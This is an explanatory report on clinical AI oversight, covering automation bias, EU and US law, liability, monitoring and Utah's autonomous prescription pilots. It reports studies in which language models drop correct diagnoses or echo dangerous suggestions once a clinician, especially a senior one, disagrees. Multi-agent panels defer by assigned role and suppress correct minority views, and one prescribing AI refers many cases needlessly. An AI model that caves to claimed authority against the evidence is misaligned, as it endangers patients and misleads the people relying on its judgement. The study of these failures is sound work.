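*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* describes how often this happens. The researchers gave eight language models, in 21 configurations, 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again after seeing an expert clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. The proportion of runs in which the AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. In cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, it rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

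Some of that movement is welcome, because the expert's list always included the right diagnosis. The models named it 20.4 percentage points more often after seeing the list, though they may have just copied it. When the researchers instead showed the models reasoning from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, they named it 5.4 points less often than they did alone. The drop varied widely between models, and was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro.

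The misguided clinician also suggested next steps, and reviewers rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that could have led to a death, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for these suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped restore much of the lost accuracy.

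*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of pressure change an AI's answer. The researchers gave GPT-4o 308 multiple-choice questions at the level of American medical licensing exams. After it answered, they told it that it was wrong and named another option.

| Message to GPT-4o | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
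|---|---|---|
| Another answer, no reasons | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Another answer from a senior clinician, no reasons | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Another answer with reasons | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Another answer from a senior clinician, with reasons | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o wrote the reasons for the wrong answers itself when the researchers asked it to justify each wrong option, which may have made them unusually convincing to the same model. The reasons for the right answers came with the questions. The model usually accepted good reasons, but it also accepted bad ones about a third of the time. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a clinician and an AI can settle a disagreement by discussing it.

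Information unrelated to the patient also affected whether the model changed its answer. In a separate test, GPT-4o switched to the clinician's answer in 2.0% of disagreements with a medical student and 12.8% of disagreements with a specialist. The rate was 18.8% when the message claimed that the physician had been right about all nine previous cases. When three physicians all backed a wrong answer, the model changed 22.0% of its correct answers, but almost none if the message added that a clinical guideline supported its original answer. The model never saw the guideline, so a false claim about one could presumably keep it from correcting a wrong answer just as effectively.

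In one set of high-risk cases with a physician whose claimed record was perfect, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was almost the same when its final answer was wrong (91.5 out of 100) as when it was right (92.0). A hospital that uses the AI's confidence to decide which disagreements to check therefore has to use the score the AI gave before it saw the clinician's opinion.

GPT-4o is an old model, and exam questions with five options are very different from a real consultation. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect of seniority in the newer Claude Sonnet 5, where the share rose from 3.5% for a student to 14.4% for a specialist. The size of the problem depends on the model, so a hospital should test the one it plans to use. It can run the model on past cases with no clinician's opinion, with a correct one and with a wrong one, and count how many answers change.

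Suppose the AI in the invented programme reads the clinician's notes before it answers and withdraws 31% of the correct flags that the clinician disagrees with. It then misses about 6 of the 18 ill people whom only it would have flagged, so the programme finds 92 ill people instead of 98, even if a perfect test settles every remaining disagreement. The programme's records would show fewer disagreements, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the AI had improved.

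The remedy is to save the AI's answer before it receives the clinician's, and to count disagreements from those first answers. The clinician can still discuss the case with the AI afterwards. If the AI changes its answer during the discussion, the case should still go for a further check, since the change is weak evidence that the clinician was right.

### Asking several AIs instead of a second clinician

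Second readers are expensive, so a hospital may want to use more AI in their place. Some systems already imitate a case conference. Several copies of a language model, called agents, take different roles, such as cardiologist or radiologist, and discuss a patient until they reach a joint answer.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 such discussions from six systems. In 98.4% of them, agents repeated their initial views at some point when they should have gone back to the evidence. In 28.8%, the joint answer gave extra weight to an agent because of its assigned role. The rate of this rose from 35% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 69% at the third, in discussions that got that far. In 5.1%, a wrong majority suppressed a correct minority view.

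Another AI counted the failures. Medical experts checked 200 of those it recorded and rejected 48, so the true rates are probably lower. Even a much lower rate of repetition would mean that agents often agree without checking anything. Discussion didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Some systems did better than a single model working alone, but many did worse when that model was already good.

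Agents that use the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them may be little more reliable than one agent's judgement. In the invented programme, a panel of AIs that all missed the same 10 people would unanimously clear them. Using models from different suppliers might help, but the hospital would have to measure how often those models miss the same patients.

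A panel of agents can still be useful if the hospital treats disagreement among them as a reason for a clinician to look again. That requires each agent to answer separately before any discussion, and the clinician to see the dissenting answers as well as the joint one. Many systems merge the answers into a single confident summary, which removes the disagreement that should have led to a check.

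## Meeting the law and settling who is liable

A hospital that arranges a further check when a clinician and the AI disagree is usually doing more than the law requires. The main EU and US rules cover the software's accuracy and the clinician's ability to review and reject its output. They don't impose a general duty to make such a check or set a minimum for how many of the AI's errors a clinician must catch.

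### Accuracy and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that an outside body has to assess before they go on sale. Device law sorts devices by risk, from class I up to class III. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists devices in class IIa and above as high-risk, along with most classes of laboratory test. Software that informs a diagnosis usually falls in class IIa or higher, so the AI in the invented screening programme would almost certainly be high-risk.

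Devices that a hospital makes for its own use generally don't count as high-risk unless an outside body has assessed them. A European hospital that built its own AI, as the children's hospital in Toronto did for kidney scans, could therefore fall outside the high-risk duties.

Article 15 requires the supplier to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by which measures. It doesn't set a required figure or specify a comparator. COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices* explains that proof that a device works on patients comes from clinical studies under device law. A supplier can meet these duties with figures from other hospitals' patients, so a hospital still needs its own external validation or silent trial.

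Article 14 deals with oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
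- stop the system safely

The article requires a second opinion only for remote biometric identification, such as software matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The Act contains no such rule for software that flags a tumour.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

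Article 26 also requires the hospital to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. This minimum is too short for screening, where missed cancers can take years to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months couldn't look up what the AI had reported about those patients.

Patients may not learn that a hospital uses AI. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as emergency triage. This requirement doesn't cover a device that is high-risk only because of medical device law, although other laws may still require the hospital to tell patients.

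### When the EU duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies to medical devices |
|---|---|
| Already in force | A duty to support staff in learning about AI, and permission to use sensitive data to look for bias |
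| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which high-risk duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14, 15 and 26 start to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems meant for public authorities |

A supplier that has lawfully put one unit of a model on the EU market before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption also covers organisations that use the model. If the invented programme were a private company and bought its AI in 2027, Article 26 might never apply to that system. A publicly run hospital would probably have to comply by 2030, but should ask a lawyer whether it counts as a public authority.

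This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off major redesigns afterwards, including ones that would make the software more accurate. A hospital also can't assume that a product on sale in 2029 meets Articles 14 and 15, so it has to ask when the model first went on the market and what has changed since.

The duties themselves may also shrink. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for a device if device law protects people at least as well and overall protection doesn't fall. Those include the articles on accuracy and oversight but not Article 26, which sets the hospital's duties, so the hospital's duties are more secure than the supplier's. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices.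 It had not been adopted by mid-2026.

The Omnibus softened the training duty that already applies. Hospitals and suppliers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A short online course might be enough. Even 20 hours of training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from automation bias, so a hospital that relies on this duty alone will have little protection against it.

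Another change makes subgroup analysis easier. A hospital may now use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to look for bias that could affect their health, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. It must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The new article doesn't require hospitals to look for bias, so patients in a small group still depend on the hospital's willingness to check.

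### How US law exempts software that a clinician can review

In the United States, the main legal question is whether software counts as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must pass all four parts of a test:

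1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

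The FDA's examples show how much the details matter:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Lists treatments for glaucoma in order of priority, using the patient's record | Exempt, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
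| Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulated as a device |
| Measures or marks an abnormality on a scan | Regulated as a device |
| Gives recommendations directly to patients | Meets the definition of a device |

Image-reading AI can never pass the first part, even if two radiologists review every result. The AI in the Swedish and British breast-screening studies would therefore be a device in the US. A language model that reads symptoms and laboratory values and suggests diagnoses could avoid the device rules. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce those rules even when such software offers a single diagnosis, as long as the alternatives are very unlikely and a clinician reviews and finalises the result.

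The fourth part of the test is the closest US law comes to the demand for clinician oversight. The FDA recommends that suppliers meet it by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software, which patients the data came from and how well the software performed. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing. The guidance isn't binding, so suppliers may meet the test in other ways.

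Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth part because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasons. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alert that predicts illness within hours would therefore probably be a device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The FDA's examples leave a wide gap between a prediction for the next 24 hours and one for the 90 days after a lung transplant. The latter may avoid the device rules.

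The agency also judges urgency by the task, although a clinician may be short of time for any task. A doctor with a minute per file can't study the reasons for a recommendation about back pain any better than the reasons for a sepsis alert. The supplier of the back pain tool would still keep its exemption, because the exemption depends on the purpose the supplier intends. The FDA mentions that some suppliers may need to test usability, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

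Patients ask for both proven accuracy and clinician oversight, but the exemption allows oversight to replace proof of accuracy. If a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, the FDA doesn't check the software's accuracy as it would for a device. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only its diagnosis, so letting clinicians review the basis may not be a reasonable substitute for that check.

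The exemption can still be defended. Much of this software looks up guidelines or warns about drug interactions, and a full device review of every such tool would delay useful products and raise their cost. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA's commissioner presented the January 2026 changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The agency made the changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. A hospital therefore can't infer anything about a product's accuracy from the fact that the FDA doesn't regulate it.

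### Insurance denials and professional standards

Some American states have passed laws on insurers' decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision, which gives legal force to the promise that no patient loses care because of a score alone.

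A physician could still comply by signing hundreds of the AI's denials without reading them. An Arizona law passed in 2025 addresses this more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An inspector could test compliance by checking how long each review took and how often the director disagreed with the software.

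Both laws govern insurers, so neither protects a nurse or doctor whose hospital disciplines them for not following an algorithm. A hospital that wants its staff to override the AI when they have good reason should put that protection in its employment rules.

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medical device regulations cover clinical AI that counts as a device, and clinicians still answer to their professional regulators for the care they give. In 2025 the World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' organisations, adopted a statement on AI calling for a physician to stay involved in decisions about patients. The statement is guidance for the profession and does not bind hospitals or suppliers.

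### Complying without catching errors

The table compares the five claims behind the patients' conditions with the EU and US rules. The last column lists what a hospital would still have to find out for itself.

| What patients ask for | EU, for high-risk devices from August 2028 | US device law | What the hospital still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is accurate enough | The supplier reaches an appropriate level and declares it | Device rules apply unless the software is exempt | The AI does well enough on local patients at the chosen threshold |
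| Somebody has proved it | Device law requires clinical evidence | For exempt software, the FDA recommends describing the test results | The results hold in external validation or a silent trial |
| A clinician reviews the output | The hospital assigns competent, trained people | Exempt software lets the clinician review its basis | Reviewers catch enough planted errors |
| The clinician has the final say | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output | Exempt software doesn't replace or direct the clinician's judgement | The clinician's decision takes effect without delay |
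| A disagreement leads to a further check | No general duty | No general duty | Staff follow a written protocol |

Suppose the invented programme gives its clinicians a course on automation bias, a button for rejecting the AI's flags and the authority to use it. It then plants 50 errors, and the clinicians catch only 10. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 sets no minimum catch rate for the programme to meet.

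A regulator could still argue that this isn't effective oversight, since Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee "effectively". It could also argue that a clinician with a minute per file lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. Both readings are reasonable, and future technical standards may define these terms more precisely. Until then, a hospital can't know what result a regulator would accept, and a regulator would have trouble proving that a particular result was too low.

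*Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the duty to keep people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't properly address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many files each clinician has to review, whether a colleague is available and how long it takes to reject a flag.

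Awareness alone is a weak remedy, so a hospital should test its reviewers with planted errors and keep the results in case a regulator or court asks for them.

### Who people think should be responsible

In most countries, a patient who sues a clinician has to show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. AI makes that standard less certain. When a clinician follows wrong advice from the software or overrides correct advice, a court has to decide whether a reasonable clinician would have done the same.

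Most people would look to the doctor first. An American survey from around 2021 asked 750 physicians and 1,007 members of the public who should be held responsible when AI makes an error:

| Who should be responsible | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66% | 57% |
| The supplier | 33% | 44% |
| The organisation that bought the AI | 23% | 29% |
| The regulator | 23% | 23% |

The columns add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have held more than one party responsible. Physicians were less likely than the public to blame the physician, but more than half still did.

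Clinicians elsewhere are just as divided. Of 487 people working in pathology in 59 countries, 50% thought the pathologist should bear the main responsibility for an AI error, and 44% thought the pathologist and the supplier should share it equally. Among 669 Korean doctors, 49% put the responsibility on doctors, 19% on the companies that make the AI, and 31% on patients who had consented to its use. The last view would leave injured patients to bear the losses from an error they could not have detected.

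Interviews in France show why the parties find it hard to agree on liability. Physicians refused to accept criminal liability for errors made by a tool they couldn't understand. Industry representatives wanted to avoid liability for injuries because they thought it would hold back development. Regulators worried that clinicians and patients would avoid AI until someone settled who was liable.

Patients can also claim against the maker of a defective product under product liability law. An EU directive from 2024 explicitly treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective, and one missed illness doesn't prove that. The AI in the invented programme misses 10 of 100 ill people even when it works as described.

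### How fear of a lawsuit can change a diagnosis

A patient's lawyer can also use the record of the AI's output. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and other researchers, people acting as jurors read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had flagged the illness than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms tended to make them less likely to hold the radiologist liable.

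Real juries hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case before deciding, and many claims settle without a trial. The experiment therefore can't show how often radiologists would lose such cases. But clinicians who expect jurors to react this way may change their behaviour even if that expectation is wrong.

In the invented programme, the AI alone flags 493 people, 18 of whom are ill. If a clinician clears them all, those 18 will have a record showing that the AI correctly flagged them and the clinician dismissed the warning. Sending all 493 for a biopsy would put 475 healthy people through a needless procedure, but few of them are likely to sue, because each had a warning that seemed to justify it.

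The hospital may think that finding 18 more illnesses doesn't justify that many needless biopsies, but a clinician who fears a lawsuit might order them all.

Liability can also push clinicians to accept the AI's negative results. If they expect a court to be more lenient when the AI missed the illness too, they have less reason to act on their own suspicion. A clinician who deferred to the AI in every case would miss the 8 ill people whom only the clinician would otherwise have flagged, and the programme would be paying for a review that changed nothing.

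Some pressure of this kind is useful, because a clinician who dismisses a flag in two seconds should have to explain why. It becomes harmful when following the AI is safer for the clinician than using good judgement. The best remedy in the example is to have a second clinician check the cases that only the AI flagged. This finds more illness with fewer false alarms than accepting all of the AI's results. It also puts a colleague's opinion on record, rather than only the first clinician's decision to ignore a warning.

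A hospital can reduce the fear further by recording how often the AI is right when its clinicians disagree with it. A juror who hears only that "the AI flagged the tumour" may assume that its flags are usually right. A clinician on trial would want the jury to know that, in the invented programme, about 96% of the flags the clinician disagrees with are false alarms.

### Settling responsibility before something goes wrong

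Patients don't always blame the people who could have prevented an error. Before launching an AI tool, a hospital can work through the likely failures with its supplier and insurer, and decide which records would show what happened.

| Why the programme missed an illness | Who could have prevented it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| An update made the AI less sensitive | The supplier, and the hospital if it skipped its own test | The software version and the test results for it |
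| The threshold didn't suit local patients | Whoever chose the threshold | The results of the silent trial |
| The clinician had a minute per file | The hospital | Staffing levels and the time spent on each file |
| The clinician dismissed a correct flag without looking | The clinician | A log showing that nobody opened the file |

The purchase contract should state who pays in each case, as far as local law allows, and require the supplier to announce updates in advance. Suppliers may try to pass all responsibility to the clinician through a clause that describes the product as advice. A hospital that accepts such a clause should at least know that it has agreed to cover faults it can't see or fix.

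The hospital should save the AI's first answer, what the clinician saw on the screen, and the reason for the final decision. These records can help the hospital defend itself, but a patient's lawyer can also use them if they show that clinicians clear most flags without opening the file. Deleting them early would make that problem harder to find and would look worse in court. The hospital could instead promise to defend clinicians who follow the disagreement protocol and record their reasons, even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

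## Monitoring after launch and deciding when review can be reduced

The records used to determine who was responsible for an error can also reveal a fault before it harms many patients. A system that passed every test before launch can get worse because the supplier updates it, the patient population changes or clinicians start checking less carefully.

For each case, the hospital should save the software version, the AI's score, the clinician's decision, the review time and what later turned out to be true. It can then calculate the AI's accuracy overall and for each patient group, how often clinicians reject its results, and whether the clinician or the AI was right in those cases. Harm reports from staff and patients add cases missing from these figures, though a low number of reports may only mean that people don't report harm.

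### Finding the illnesses nobody tested for

Hospitals usually learn the truth only about patients they test further. In the invented programme, when a clinician reviews all 10,000 people and can see the AI's results, 283 have a biopsy:

| Invented figures | People | Ill | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags, clinician agrees | 280 | 85 | Yes |
| AI flags, clinician clears | 305 | 5 | No |
| AI clears, clinician adds | 3 | 3 | Yes |
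| Both clear | 9,412 | 7 | No |

The AI flagged 85 of the 88 people known to be ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 97% when it is really 90%. It also flagged all 195 healthy people who had a biopsy, so its specificity among those tested appears to be zero.

To correct this, the programme can test a random sample of the people it would otherwise send home and weight the results to represent the whole group. For example, if it tests one in five of the 305 people whose flags the clinician dismissed, it counts each ill person it finds as five. A biopsy would be hard to justify for people whom both the AI and the clinician cleared, so the programme would need a harmless test for them, such as another scan.

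That last group is the hardest to measure. If the programme tests 1,000 of the 9,412, each ill person found represents about nine in the group, but nearly half the time the sample will contain no ill people. The AI's estimated sensitivity would be 97% with no ill people in the sample, 88% with one and 80% with two. The programme can get a steadier estimate by combining several months, by testing more of the people whose scores fell just below the threshold (and giving each of them less weight), and by checking disease registers for people who fall ill later.

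### Noticing a change before the outcomes arrive

Some faults show up sooner in a simple count of how many people the AI flags. If the programme screens 10,000 people a month and the AI normally flags about 585, chance alone will rarely take the number below 515 or above 655. A fault like the one in Toronto, where the AI flagged every kidney, would be obvious on the first day.

An update that halved the AI's sensitivity would be much harder to detect. Most of the people the AI flags are healthy, so the number flagged would fall only from 585 to about 540, which is within the normal range. Confirmed illnesses would fall from 88 to about 59 a month. Random variation alone would rarely take that number below 60, so the programme would have roughly an even chance of noticing the drop in the first month, after missing about 29 more ill people than usual.

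It is safer for a hospital to test every update on a fixed set of past patient files before using it in care. If the old version finds 90 of the 100 ill people in the set and the new one finds 45, the hospital can keep the old version. It should not give these files to the supplier, who might tune the software to them.

### When to pause the system, and who can do it

A hospital should write its rules for pausing before launch, when nobody is yet defending the system's results. The invented programme could use these:

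| What happens | What the programme does | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may be putting a patient in danger | Ignores its result for that patient and reports the case | Any clinician |
| A fault appears to affect many files | Switches the AI off | The senior clinician on duty |
| An update does worse on the fixed set of files | Keeps the old version | The technical lead |
| Confirmed illnesses fall below 60 in a month | Has clinicians read every file without the AI until it finds the cause | The clinical director |
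| The AI does worse than clinicians for one group of patients | Stops using it for that group | The clinical director |
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors | Gives each reviewer fewer files | The clinical director |

The clinician on duty should be able to switch the AI off without permission, but a committee with at least one member from outside the project should decide when to switch it back on. Minor problems should get a milder response than a pause, because clinicians working without the AI find fewer ill people and raise more false alarms.

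Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, is an example of such rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the state or the company end the pilot at any time for any reason. It lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks and doesn't specify how bad a result would have to be for the state to stop the pilot.

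### A rejection rate that falls from 12% to 3%

Suppose clinicians in the hypothetical programme reject 1,200 of the AI's 10,000 results in the first month and 300 in the sixth. A manager may think clinicians have come to trust the AI more, while a safety officer may think they have stopped checking its results.

Neither rate is good or bad in itself. The AI makes 505 mistakes in 10,000 cases (495 false alarms and 10 missed illnesses), so a perfect reviewer would reject about 5% of its results. In the first month, clinicians must have rejected at least 695 correct results. In the sixth month, if the AI hadn't changed, they let at least 205 mistakes through. The clinician in the earlier example also rejected about 3% of results and was nearly always right.

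The table shows what each of four explanations would predict.

| | Better AI | Easier patients | Automation bias | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the fixed set of files | Rises | Same | Same | Same |
| Share of difficult cases | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
| Disagreements when a clinician judges a sample without seeing the AI's results | Fall | Fall | Same | Same |
| Planted errors caught | Same | Same | Fall | Fall |
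| Planted errors caught when reviewers get more time | Same | Same | Still low | Recover |

The programme can test the second explanation with arithmetic. Suppose that in the first month 40% of cases were difficult, and clinicians rejected 27% of the AI's results in those and 2% in the rest, which gives 12% overall. If difficult cases fell to 20% of the total and nothing else changed, the rejection rate would be 7%. Easier patients alone could bring it down to 3% only if difficult cases fell to 4% of the total, which the programme would surely have noticed.

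Planted errors help test the last two explanations. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 at launch and only 25 of 50 six months later, the drop is too large to be chance. The programme could then give half of the reviewers twice as long per file. If they do much better than the others, the main problem is time, and the programme needs more reviewers or fewer files. If they don't, reviewers may be relying too much on the AI, and the programme could hide its result until the clinician has recorded a judgement. The two problems often occur together, since automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

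One harmless possibility is that clinicians have learned which of the AI's results they can rely on. If so, they would reject fewer correct results and still catch as many planted errors as before.

### Diabetic eye screening without a clinician

When no clinician reviews the cases, there are no rejections to count, so the evidence from before launch has to be stronger. The best-known example is LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease and was authorised by the FDA in 2018. The 900-person trial described earlier required a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The AI exceeded both thresholds, and its sensitivity was 87.2%.

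Only about 200 of the participants had the disease, so the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 82% to 91%. The AI would have failed if the trial had used the invented programme's stricter pass mark, which requires the bottom of the interval to be above 85%.

This task suits an autonomous system better than most tasks do. The AI checks images for a single disease, and an eye specialist examines the people it flags, so only its negative results go unchecked. The disease usually develops slowly, and regular screening gives the AI another chance to find what it missed. Still, it misses about 13 of every 100 people who have the disease. A clinic could have a specialist read a random sample of the images the AI marked negative to see whether the miss rate is rising.

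A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested whether the convenience helps. It enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI eye examination during a clinic visit had it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined within six months. If the AI is as sensitive in young people as in adults, it would detect diabetic eye disease in about 87 of every 100 who have it. Referral would detect it in only about 22 within six months, even if the specialists made no mistakes, because the others wouldn't have been examined. Only 64% of the young people with an abnormal AI result then saw a specialist, so about 56 of the 100 would get further care. The trial measured attendance and didn't show that the AI examination protected anyone's eyesight.

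### Utah's staged reduction of review

Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the old prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

The pilot began in January 2026, and the agreement reduces physicians' involvement over three stages. Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, began a similar pilot in October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the stages of Nolla's pilot.

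| Physician's review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

The second stage is a bigger change than it looks because a physician who reviews a prescription after the pharmacy has it can limit the harm from a mistake but may be too late to prevent it. In the third stage, physicians don't see most mistakes. If one renewal in 200 were harmful and the AI handled 1,000 a month, a 10% sample of one month's renewals would have a 39% chance of including a harmful one. Over six months, the chance would rise to 95%. Sampling is therefore better at catching common faults than rare ones.

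Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic was still in the first stage after seven months, and gives results for the first five. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The reviewing physician agreed with 655 of these (91%) and wanted more information about the other 65. After a second physician reviewed those 65, at least one physician had supported 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 280 requests to a physician, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 87 of them (31%).

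The 97% figure is generous because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. If they had also reviewed the other 655 and questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have supported only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. It is reassuring that the AI's decisions seem ordinary, but if physicians often disagree with each other, one physician's agreement is weak evidence that a renewal is safe.

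The American College of Physicians likewise argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. The reviewing physicians also judged each renewal on information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new illness, it and the physician could agree and both be wrong. In May, the state examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The slides list stronger record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

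The reviewers behind these results worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it had analysed as minor to moderate at most.

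In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason applies only to the first stage, and the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) criticises the later stages for making human review episodic. The department also says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before each reduction in review, but again gives no figure.

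Utah has tightened some of its rules since then. It dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list and let the board choose a physician to oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Nolla must report harmful events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. HealthDay reports that two newer pilots, one for prescription renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy, need the regulators' written approval before they can reduce human oversight. This is a better rule than reducing oversight after a fixed number of patients, if the regulators look at the results first.

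A prescription can carry a clinician's name even if no clinician checked it. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. For Doctronic, the state has agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI authorised, but patients can still sue.

### The argument that some care is better than none

The case for AI working alone is strongest where there are few doctors. Doctronic points out in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that some have no provider at all. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) also presents the pilot as a response to provider shortages and cost. Requiring a clinician in these places would protect patients from the AI's mistakes, but some might then run out of blood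 pressure tablets and go untreated, which would be worse.

The reply is that people with money and a nearby clinic would then keep their doctors, while poor and rural patients would get a system with fewer checks. Those patients would also be less likely to discover a mistake, because they rarely see anyone who might notice it. And if AI becomes the accepted answer to a shortage of clinicians, the state has less reason to train and pay more of them.

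Both arguments depend on what patients would do without the AI, which a pilot can measure. Doctronic renews only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, so it can't help people who have never managed to see one. It also sells video visits with a physician for $39 and has more than 100 physicians in Utah. For many of its users, the alternative is therefore a short, fairly cheap consultation, though some can't afford even that. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah officials expect savings in money and time, especially in rural areas, but about three months into the pilot the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

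A hospital can often reduce review without abolishing it. Suppose the invented programme reaches a region with no clinician. The AI alone would find 90 of the 100 ill people there, compared with none if nobody screened them. Alternatively, a clinician in another city could read only the flagged files. In the earlier example, this missed five more ill people but spared 300 healthy people a biopsy. Avoiding those biopsies could matter more than the five missed illnesses in a region with few clinicians to perform them.

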